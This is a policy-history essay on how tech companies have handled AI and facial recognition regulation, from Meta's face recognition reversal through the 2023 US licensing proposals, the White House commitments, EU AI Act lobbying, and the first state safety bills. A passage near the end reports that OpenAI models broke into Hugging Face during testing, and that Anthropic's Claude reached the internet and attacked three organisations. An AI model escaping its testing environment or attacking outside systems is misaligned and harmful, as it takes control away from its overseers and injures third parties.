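Unlike Google and Axon, Meta gave up something that people were using, but it could reverse the decision fairly easily. *Facebook, But Not Meta, Ends Face Recognition* (Tsai, 2021) quotes the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who pointed out that Meta was keeping DeepFace, its face recognition model. With the model and its users' photographs, Meta could compute new templates at any time.

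Meta began using face recognition again in October 2024, to detect ads that use a celebrity's picture to lure people into scams. When Meta suspects such an ad, its software compares the face in it with public figures' profile pictures, according to Meta's *Testing new ways to combat scams*. The company also tested face matching to help people recover hijacked accounts. Both uses are much narrower than identifying everybody in a photograph, and they fit the uses Pesenti had reserved in 2021. But Meta had given the lack of clear national rules as a reason for stopping, and there were still none when it resumed. It left Illinois and Texas out of the first trials.

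Glasses that identify strangers would be much harder to describe as a narrow use. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was planning an identification feature, which staff called Name Tag, for its smart glasses. Meta was still considering whom the glasses should recognise. A feature limited to the wearer's friends would resemble Facebook's old photo tagging, while one that worked on passers-by would affect people who had never agreed to it.

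### Who supplied the police instead

The withdrawals did little to keep face recognition from police, because other companies were already selling it. In a typical case, Edmonton police admitted in February 2020 that some employees had used Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs copied from the internet. The force told the privacy commissioner only after a data breach exposed Clearview's client list, according to Alberta OIPC's *Commissioner Comments on Edmonton Police Service's Use of Clearview AI's Facial Recognition* (2020).

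Edmonton police began using software from the Japanese company NEC to search mugshots in 2022, according to IAPP's *Edmonton police using facial recognition software to help identify criminal suspects*. The police say hundreds of law enforcement agencies around the world use the same product. The French company Idemia supplies three forces in Ontario, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to test facial recognition body cams from Axon*.

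Most American police forces do not have to report how often they search for a face, so no national figures compare use before and after 2020. Clearview said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies were using its software in January 2020, and about 3,100 in 2021. These figures come from the seller, and some agencies may only have tried the product, but they give no sign that the June 2020 pledges shrank the market. The Daily Herald reported that face recognition led to 1,300 arrests in the two years to December 2025 in London, where police scan crowds with live cameras.

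The June 2020 pledges never clearly covered the deportation agency ICE, which now has an app, Mobile Fortify, that lets officers scan faces in the street. ICE plans to give a version to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies, according to an internal document that the news site 404 Media obtained. This version would compare a scanned face with more than 250 million government records, then either tell the officer not to detain the person under ICE's authority or supply a reference code for getting more information from ICE. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026), a fierce critique, adds that the government deployed Mobile Fortify without the legally required privacy assessments.

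In the best-known wrongful arrest, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter on video. The pledges by IBM, Amazon and Microsoft would not have prevented this, because the contractor that supplied the software used algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reports that the ACLU filed two more suits over arrests that followed false matches, one in Maryland in April 2026 and one in Florida that June.

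Axon's pause probably affected supply more than the three pledges of 2020. Axon dominated the market and Motorola also held back, so police could not easily buy a body camera that recognised faces. In such a concentrated market, Schelling's *k*, the smallest group that benefits from restraint, may be only one or two firms. But police can still run other software on the footage afterwards. *Vendor pitches facial recognition layer for Flock camera data* (Kimery, 2026) describes a company, Vidizmo, that offers to add face recognition to data exported from Flock's licence-plate cameras.

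### Local bans and the bill in Congress

The withdrawals may have done more for public debate, since campaigners could say that even the makers had doubts. EFF welcomed Meta's shutdown as great news for the movement against the technology. But in May 2019, before any of these companies except Google had held back the technology, San Francisco banned its city agencies from using facial recognition. The protests of 2020 would also have helped campaigners anyway, and public opposition helped push the companies into their pauses.

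Several states and dozens of cities have tried to restrict police use of face recognition. Unlike a company's pledge, a local ban applies whichever vendor the police use. But New Orleans allowed police to use the technology again in 2022, and officers in cities with bans have asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them, according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025).

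The United States still has no federal law on facial recognition. On 25 September 2026 five Democrats, including Senator Ed Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal, reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. The bill would stop federal agencies from using facial recognition and other biometric surveillance (IANS, *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition*, 2026) unless Congress explicitly authorised a system (Kimery, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, 2026). It would reach local police by requiring states to pass matching bans to keep certain federal grants.

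This bill starts from a ban, so a vendor would give up far more by supporting it than by supporting the kind of law that Microsoft and Amazon had requested. It has poor prospects in the current Congress. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in the same month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If the moratorium bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

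## OpenAI and Microsoft propose licensing in 2023, and companies sign voluntary commitments instead

OpenAI asked Congress for a stronger rule than any of the facial recognition companies had requested. On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT, chief executive Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, said he couldn't recall large companies coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them". Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner, published a similar proposal nine days later.

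### What Altman proposed

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the three witnesses what two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, published the exchange. Altman had three:

- A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away.
- The government would set safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's control. A model would have to pass before release.
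- Independent experts, and not only the company or the agency, would check whether the model met the standards.

In his opening statement, Altman had suggested licences for both "development and release". Together, his answers imply that a company would apply before training a very powerful model, test the finished model, show the results to outside auditors and release it only if it passed. The agency could later withdraw permission. He did not say how long the agency could take or who would set the pass mark, but his proposal was still far more specific than Sundar Pichai's request for "appropriate new rules" in 2020.

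Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the licence for later systems, as companies approached artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025) loosely defines AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. The licence would not have applied to anything OpenAI was selling, so the request did not reduce its sales at the time, though a real licensing agency could have greatly restricted the company later.

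Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw the line. Altman said the easiest way would be to set a threshold for the amount of computing that goes into a model, and that the threshold would have to change as algorithms improved. Suppose the threshold is 100 units, and researchers then find a method that needs half as much computing for the same result. A model trained with 60 units would now be as capable as an older one trained with 120, but it would need no licence.

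Altman preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, and gave the examples of manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour and helping to create new biological agents. Such a threshold is closer to the danger, but a developer can test for capabilities only once it has a model, whereas it knows how much computing it plans to use before training starts. A licence for development would therefore probably need a computing threshold, at least as a first filter.

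Altman was much vaguer about lawsuits. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether somebody harmed by ChatGPT could sue OpenAI, Altman said the question was beyond his legal expertise, though he agreed that companies should have clear responsibility. A licence would also have bound OpenAI's main competitors, but liability would probably have cost OpenAI more than most of them because it had the best-known product.

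### What Microsoft added

Smith (2023) set out Microsoft's version on 25 May in *Governing AI*, a blueprint for AI policy. The company thought existing law could handle most uses of AI, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023). It made an exception for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. It wanted new law, a new agency and licences for the most capable of these.

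Microsoft also wanted the government to license the data centres that train and run such models. This would have made a model licence easier to enforce, since an unlicensed developer would have had trouble finding anywhere to train. Microsoft runs many data centres and would have needed these licences, but so would smaller cloud companies. The company also proposed "know your customer" duties for advanced models, similar to the identity checks that banks make to prevent fraud.

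The blueprint went beyond licensing in other ways. It called for "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the electrical grid, water systems and city traffic, as Microsoft's *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* explains. It also proposed building on the voluntary risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?*

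Microsoft said it supported licensing because "not all actors are well-intentioned or well-equipped" to deal with powerful models. MediaPost's *Microsoft Calls For New Agency To Oversee And License AI* reported that the company endorsed Altman's proposal for an agency. Microsoft's support adds little to the case for the proposal, because its AI products depended on OpenAI's models and the two companies had similar interests in the outcome.

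In September 2023 Microsoft went further and backed a plan by Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, for licensing under an independent oversight body. The two led the subcommittee that had heard Altman testify. Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) supported their approach as "a sensible balance". This endorsement mattered more than a blueprint of Microsoft's own because the senators could quote it when seeking votes. But the plan was a framework and not yet a bill, so Microsoft did not have to show which clauses it would accept, and Congress never enacted the plan.

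### Whom a licence would keep out

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman and also wanted safety reviews before release, warned of regulatory capture. He made Stigler's old point about control over entry, saying that Congress might appear to act while imposing so many requirements that "only the big players can do it".

Altman had anticipated the objection, telling Senator Peter Welch that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. He warned against burdens that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't", and proposed a lighter framework for less capable models from start-ups, researchers and open-source developers.

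This reply deals with only part of the problem, because the threshold would depend on a model's capability and not on the company's revenue. A start-up with forty employees would lose its exemption and need a licence as soon as it built a model good enough to compete with OpenAI's best. On the other hand, training a leading model was already so expensive that the cost of a licence might not have changed who could try. Altman told Senator Cory Booker that there would be relatively few such developers, and that a small number would be easier to watch. That is true, but having few developers would also benefit OpenAI, which expected to be one of them.

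Licensing is also harder to enforce for open models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for anyone to download and run. An agency can order a company to switch off a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers, but withdrawing a licence would do little once thousands of people had copied the weights. A careful agency might therefore refuse to let anyone publish a model above the threshold. Altman's exemption covered less capable open models but didn't resolve this case. OpenAI had not published the weights of GPT-4, its best model at the time, so such a refusal would have hurt its open competitors and not OpenAI.

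IBM disagreed with this approach. Its witness, Christina Montgomery, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, and to rely on existing agencies. When Graham pressed her, she conceded that some tools might need a licence. Hirono doubted that rules on uses would be enough, because the same model can generate a joke or something close to election fraud.

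Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned that any new agency would be helpless without money and scientific expertise: "you guys will run circles around 'em". A weak agency could leave the public worse off than no agency at all if companies could cite its licence as proof of safety.

### The White House commitments

President Joe Biden's administration could not create a licensing agency without Congress, but it could ask companies for voluntary commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had done by the end of 2024. The table below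 gives the average score for each commitment.

| Commitment | Yes-or-no indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Have insiders and outsiders attack models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 3 | 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
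| Publish models' capabilities, limits and test results | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society, including bias and privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Use AI on major social problems and educate the public | 3 | 35% |

This list included some of Altman's proposals, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside experts. But models did not have to reach a set score, and no agency could stop a release.

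The July commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company could have kept selling its existing products without doing anything new. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect, but Congress did not pass such a law.

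The White House set no penalties for breaking the commitments, created no way to monitor the companies and did not define what would count as keeping a promise. The companies promised, for example, to work on "protecting children", which could mean removing abusive images or keeping young children away from chatbots. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, they did not have to publish what they had done. When President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in 2025, the commitments stayed in place, presumably because they were not binding.

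### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

To make the promises testable, Wang and colleagues divided them into thirty indicators in the commitments' own words, such as whether a company lets only staff who need its model weights access them. A company received one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met, and zero for the others. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 cases and agreed on 363, about three quarters. The whole team settled the rest, and blamed much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

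OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta scored 67 each, IBM 53, and Nvidia and Salesforce 50 each. Palantir scored 47, Cohere 43 and Scale AI 40, while Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI scored 37 each. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13. The average was 53 percent.

The study gives two average scores for weight security, 17 percent in its abstract and 23 percent in its detailed results. They differ only because Palantir is counted as having published nothing in the abstract but has full marks in the detailed results. Weight security scored lowest of the eight either way, although someone who stole a model's weights could run it without any of the developer's safeguards.

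The score for marking AI-generated content is inflated because companies that made no sound or image models passed automatically, which gave them four of the thirty points. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was about 84 percent, still the highest for any commitment.

Scores on individual indicators are more informative than the totals. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

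Public documents can show that a company rewards people who report flaws, or that it has published its safety tests. But a score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke a promise, because it may have kept the promise without saying so publicly. A company can reasonably stay silent about how it secures its model weights, since a full description could help thieves. Silence about rewards is much harder to justify, because they work only if outsiders know about them.

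The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even where the company's other actions counteracted it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The scores also don't measure whether the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's normal business was already closer to what the White House wanted. Measuring change would require scoring the same companies before July 2023 as well. OpenAI's first place is decent evidence that it tests its models and publishes more than most, but weak evidence about whether it would accept a regulator that could block a release.

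### The 2025 hearing

On 8 May 2025 Altman and Smith testified together before the Senate Commerce Committee. Republicans now held the Senate and the White House. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be if the United States followed Europe and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

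Altman argued that American influence depends on people around the world choosing American products. He said developers need computing, algorithms and data, and that if rules restricted any of these, customers would choose a better product from elsewhere. He told another senator that OpenAI's new features often reached the EU late because releasing a model there involved a long process. OpenAI had been lobbying in Brussels over the EU's AI Act.

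He had also become less supportive of government standards. Asked whether NIST needed to set standards for AI, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three witnesses, including Smith, said yes. Altman wanted the industry to work out standards first and a government body to adopt them afterwards. He still valued outside testing, but he was answering a question about voluntary tests. Of his three proposals from 2023, he had rejected the first, wanted industry to do most of the second, and supported the third in a voluntary form.

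Smith agreed with Altman's answer to Cruz. He said the country should be "very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements", including in the states, because they would slow innovation. But he still wanted Congress to act, and favoured a light American framework that other countries might copy. Europe had passed privacy laws while the United States had not, and most large American companies had ended up following Europe's.

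Cruz's question was loaded, because someone could consistently oppose "heavy-handed" approval for AI in general and still want a licence for a few extremely dangerous models. Neither man drew that distinction in his answer, though it would have taken one sentence and both had argued for such a licence two years before.

### A change of mind or a change of government

Altman explained the change in his views to Senator Brian Schatz. He said that self-regulation was not enough and that "some policy is good", but that he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he had "learned more about how the world works".

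By then, more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and Altman thought the public generally found the models safe. China's DeepSeek had released models good enough to worry senators, and Altman described the American lead as "not a huge amount of time". If American companies are only three months ahead and a licence delays them by six, companies that the licence does not cover could take the lead.

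However, Altman had already warned Welch in 2023 that an agency might slow American companies and let China move ahead. He treated this as a problem to solve in designing the agency, not as an argument against having one. His case for licensing also rested on future models, which were two years closer by 2025. If the evidence had changed his mind about China, he could have kept the licensing proposal but with a higher threshold or a deadline for the agency's decisions.

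The political explanation fits the timing better. In 2023 Graham, a Republican, suggested licensing to Altman, and senators of both parties praised the witnesses for coming. In 2025 the chairman regarded prior approval as a European mistake, and OpenAI wanted federal help with permits, electricity and chip factories for Stargate, its $500 billion data centre project. Asking for licensing would have annoyed the people who could provide that help. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) pointed to the change of party in power, and Fortune (2025) described the new testimony as "worlds away" from the old. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, guessed that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes".

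Licensing had probably become a greater commercial burden too. A licence for distant systems would not have affected OpenAI's business in 2023, but by 2025 it might have delayed the company's next product. Altman may sincerely have come to see regulation as more dangerous just as it became more of a burden to him, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each reason mattered. Microsoft's similar change does little to settle the question, because it faced the same chairman and depended on many of the same products. Still, politics and commercial interests explain why both companies dropped licensing altogether, whereas the evidence they gave would have justified only a narrower version.

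Altman became more open to government scrutiny again in 2026, in a form that OpenAI could refuse. In September he confirmed that the Trump administration had reviewed the company's new model, Astra, and noted that the process was voluntary, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). "But we of course did it," he said, adding that working closely with government safety institutes would matter more as models became more capable. He had made the same argument about capability for a licence in 2023. The White House did not plan to publish the framework for its reviews, so outsiders could not tell what Astra had to pass or whether it could have failed. AI companies also signed a voluntary accord in September.

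## Lobbying over the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. By the time Sam Altman testified to the Senate in 2023, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had been working on amendments for about two years. OpenAI and Microsoft asked Congress that year for a licensing agency that no legislator had yet written into a bill. In Brussels, the companies were lobbying over particular clauses that would soon bind them, so their requests there are better evidence of what they wanted than testimony about a hypothetical agency.

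### A law about uses

The Commission's draft regulated uses of AI more than the technology itself. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, which rates how trustworthy people are. It classed others as high-risk, including AI in education, hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. Providers of high-risk systems had to check them against the Act's requirements, in a process called a conformity assessment, before selling them. The draft imposed only light transparency duties on chatbots and none on spam filters. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) gives an estimate that high-risk systems made up 10 to 15 percent of all AI. The report was written for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy.

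A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 did not fit this scheme because it has no single use. One customer may write poems with it and another may rank job applicants. The Commission at first saw no need even to define general-purpose systems, "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to Council minutes that Schyns quotes. In 2022 France, then chairing the Council, proposed including them. Without this change, a small firm that built a hiring tool on GPT-3 would have been responsible for a model it hadn't trained and couldn't inspect.

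### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, five months before the company launched ChatGPT. The employees worried that the EU would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper on the draft Act. TIME magazine obtained the paper from the Commission through freedom of information requests and made it public in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023).

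OpenAI praised the Act in general terms and asked for changes to four parts of it. The table compares the draft wording with OpenAI's proposals and the later changes that Perrigo reported.

| Subject | Draft in 2022 | OpenAI's proposal | Later drafts, to June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose systems | Exempt if the provider rules out high-risk uses, unless it has "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused" | Exempt if the provider rules out high-risk uses, periodically assesses misuse and "implements reasonable mitigation measures" | Not high-risk by default; separate, lighter duties for foundation models |
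| Generated text | High-risk if it would "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic" | Drop the clause and rely on the Act's labelling rules | Clause absent |
| Updates | New assessment after any "substantial modification" | No new assessment for safety changes that are unlikely to do harm | No matching change reported |
| Hiring and education | High-risk if used for recruitment, including "advertising vacancies", or for "assessing students" | High-risk if used to decide who is suitable for a job or to evaluate students' performance | Exemption for systems that only assist human decisions or do not materially affect them |

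Some of these requests would have improved the Act. Under the Council's draft, a provider lost its exemption if it had reason to expect misuse. OpenAI was right to object, because a company that never looked for misuse would have been more likely to keep the exemption than one that did. It was also reasonable to want a quick way to fix a model that produces hate speech, and to distinguish drafting a job advertisement from choosing who gets the job.

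The replacement text on general-purpose systems would have required almost no change from OpenAI. The company said it already ruled out risky uses, reviewed misuse and took measures against it, and called these practices "industry-leading". Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told TIME that the message was basically "trust us to self-regulate".

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group, said of the clause on generated text, "They got what they asked for." The June 2023 text, which TIME described as final, was Parliament's position for negotiations with the Council and the Commission that were just starting.

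Even when a later text matches a request, that does not prove the request caused the change. Google, Microsoft, trade associations and the US government had all lobbied against strict duties for general-purpose systems, and some member states had never wanted to cover them. OpenAI's paper had evidently not settled how the Act would treat these systems. In March 2023, six months after the paper, Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act proposed classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk after all, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023).

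OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its views in 2022, that the Act had "evolved substantially" since, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. It also said it had backed the later creation of a separate category for foundation models, which is a fair point in its favour because that category carried binding duties. The paper predated Altman's Senate testimony by eight months, and OpenAI may have changed its mind by then.

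### Who should carry the duties

Google and Microsoft wanted the duties to fall on deployers, the businesses that put a general-purpose model to a particular use. In July 2022 Google wrote to the Commission that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that several of the Act's requirements would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft told the Czech government, which then chaired the Council, that the Act did not need a section on such systems. It argued that nobody could comply with the high-risk rules without knowing what a tool was for.

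The argument is partly sound. A hospital knows more than Google about how its doctors use a model. But only the developer knows what data went into the model, and only the developer can retrain it. A sensible law would give each the duties it can perform. But in 2022 Google and Microsoft were asking for rules that would leave the developer with very few.

BSA, a software industry association that Microsoft created in 1988, urged the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI because they would burden developers "large and small". Sebastiano Toffaletti, who runs the European Digital SME Alliance, said that large technology companies had approached some small firms in its network to sign BSA's letter. Schyns reports that the alliance advised them not to sign because it saw no benefit for them. If the Act excluded the large developers, their customers, many of them small, would have to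 do the work of complying. This reverses the usual worry about regulatory capture, because the large firms were asking to be exempt from rules that small ones would still have to follow.

### The fight over foundation models

In May 2023, the month of his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. He later withdrew the warning and said the company had no plans to leave. Taken literally, the remark was nearly a truism, since a company that can't obey a law has to leave or break it, but Altman made it while Parliament was deciding what to require of foundation models. It was also in tension with his request for an American agency that could revoke companies' licences.

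The text that Parliament approved in June 2023 required developers of foundation models to assess foreseeable risks and, for models that generate content, to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Google and Microsoft responded with position papers for the member states, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government. Both companies wanted to remove the copyright disclosure requirement. Google wanted the law to cover only the most capable models, and only when they were deployed for high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not yet on the market. Meta sent a 134-page document proposing new wording for dozens of articles.

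Microsoft's request about independent experts seems inconsistent with its endorsement in May of Altman's licensing plan, which relied on such experts. Microsoft's next paper, in October, was closer to that plan. It asked the EU to regulate "only the most capable category of models", roughly the group its American licence would have covered. Days later Google urged negotiators to reject a special tier for advanced models. It compared the idea to regulating how a factory builds a car instead of crash-testing the car.

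European developers and governments then went further than either company. Mistral AI, a French start-up founded in May 2023, raised €105 million within about four weeks, and Germany's Aleph Alpha was also building models to compete with American companies. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, wrote that the proposed rules effectively prohibited European language models. He helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of "disproportionate compliance costs". In November France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

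Mistral had eighteen employees, so a fixed compliance cost would have hurt it far more than it would have hurt Google. That was a reasonable argument for exempting small developers, but a poor one for exempting all foundation models, because a general exemption would also have covered Google and OpenAI, with which Mistral was trying to compete.

The campaign failed in its main aim. The Act, which has taken effect in stages since August 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole.

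### Better rules or weaker ones

The companies can answer the charge of hypocrisy by saying that they support a law but want it drafted well. Smith could defend Microsoft's objections to the facial recognition moratorium in Washington State in the same way, and that defence would be partly right. The reply is most convincing when a company proposes alternative wording that would require it to do something new.

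OpenAI's 2022 paper mostly fails this test. In it, OpenAI supported adding new high-risk uses to the Act quickly, which could have widened the law, but it also welcomed a power to remove uses, and many of the duties would have fallen on its customers. A Commission source told TIME that at the June 2022 meeting "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like". On that question, the paper mainly described what the company already did.

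In 2023 the record was more mixed. OpenAI, by supporting a foundation model category, and Microsoft, in its October paper, both accepted binding duties for at least some developers. Google's position was consistent with Sundar Pichai's 2020 article, which had asked for regulation but proposed little that would bind Google. But Microsoft's deletion of the independent experts is hard to explain as better drafting, because it would have removed an outside check on developers and left them to check themselves.

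### Meetings and money

Members of the European Parliament had recorded 1,012 meetings with lobbyists about AI by mid-January 2023. Google had the most, with 28, and the European consumer organisation BEUC came second with 18. Microsoft had 14 and Meta 10. In 2023, up to 12 October, members recorded another 277 meetings on AI, of which 185 were with companies and trade associations, including seven with OpenAI. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry and twelve with civil society.

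These counts miss many meetings. Most members of Parliament could choose whether to report theirs, and their assistants, who do much of the drafting, did not have to report any. Government representatives in the Council did not have to report theirs either. The counts also don't show whether a company asked for a stricter clause or tried to delete it.

The spending figures come from the EU's transparency register, where organisations declare their own budgets. Digital companies and associations declared €97 million a year in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* that Meta spent €10 million of the 2025 total and Microsoft €7 million. Pisonero Hernández reported a narrower count for 2026,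 in which large technology companies spent €73 million. Meta again spent the most, followed by Amazon at €9 million.

These sums cover every EU policy the companies lobbied on, including the laws on digital markets and online platforms, so nobody can tell how much was spent on the AI Act. The increase shows that Brussels had become more important to the industry, but it is weak evidence about whether any one company wanted AI rules.

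### The code of practice

The Act states its duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, so the Commission appointed thirteen experts to write a code of practice with the details. About 1,000 participants could comment. Two campaign groups concluded in a report that model developers had better access to the drafters than other participants and "weakened the rules around advanced AI" (Euronews, 2025). The US government also wrote to the Commission to object to the code. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that developers had "obtained important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code", according to IAPP.

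The Commission published the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Its first signatories included 26 companies. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories. Google had earlier cast doubt on whether it would take part. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

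Signing the code is voluntary, but unlike the White House commitments of 2023, it is backed by binding law. Companies that refuse must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Signing brings a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, so it is only weak evidence that a company is enthusiastic about regulation. Meta refused and may face some extra paperwork, but it was candid about its opposition.

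### The delays

Before the code appeared, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission in an open letter to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. The rules on general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, and Mistral signed the code. But in November the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses, which were due to take effect in August 2026.

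The Council gave the amendment final approval in June 2026. The compliance deadline is now 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applications, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The amendment was partly a concession to industry, but it also banned AI systems that make nude images of real people without their consent and shortened the grace period for companies to start marking AI-generated content.

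Campaigners and officials explain the delay differently. The Business and Human Rights Centre reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group, attributed the wider package of changes to digital law largely to lobbying by technology companies. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the official reason, that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before the rules applied. Both explanations can be true, because it is hard to comply with a requirement when nobody has settled how to measure it. The EU could have delayed for that reason without any pressure from companies, or used it to justify a delay that companies wanted anyway.

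Google and Microsoft had argued for years that the EU should regulate high-risk uses of AI instead of general-purpose models, but the rules for models now apply and most of the rules for high-risk uses do not.

### The Commission's powers and their first test

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). These powers resemble those of the agency that Altman proposed in 2023, except that a developer does not need a licence before releasing a model. The Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those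 are not enough.

The first cases arose from tests that went wrong that summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the AI Office sent both companies requests for information because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

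The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has publicly said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Microsoft had asked in 2023 for an exemption for models not yet on the market. Such an exemption can matter because a model can do harm outside the company before anyone sells it. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code's safety chapter. If either company now relies on the research exemption, it will be arguing that the Act, which the code was written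 to implement, does not cover a model that attacked other organisations.

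## How AI companies treated safety bills in California, New York and Illinois, 2024 to 2026

American state bills on AI safety were short, covered only the most powerful models and usually came to a vote within months. This made it harder for a company to praise a bill in general while working against particular clauses, as companies could with the EU's AI Act. The six most prominent bills came from California, New York and Illinois, and OpenAI and Anthropic took a public position on most of them.

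All six bills start from the same threshold, a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, about five times common estimates for GPT-4's training. None would have required a licence. The table gives the main terms of each bill in its latest version.

| Bill | Bans release at unreasonable risk | Outside audit | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Highest penalty per violation | Outcome |
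|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Yes | Yearly | 72 hours | 30% of the cost of the computing used in training | Vetoed in September 2024 |
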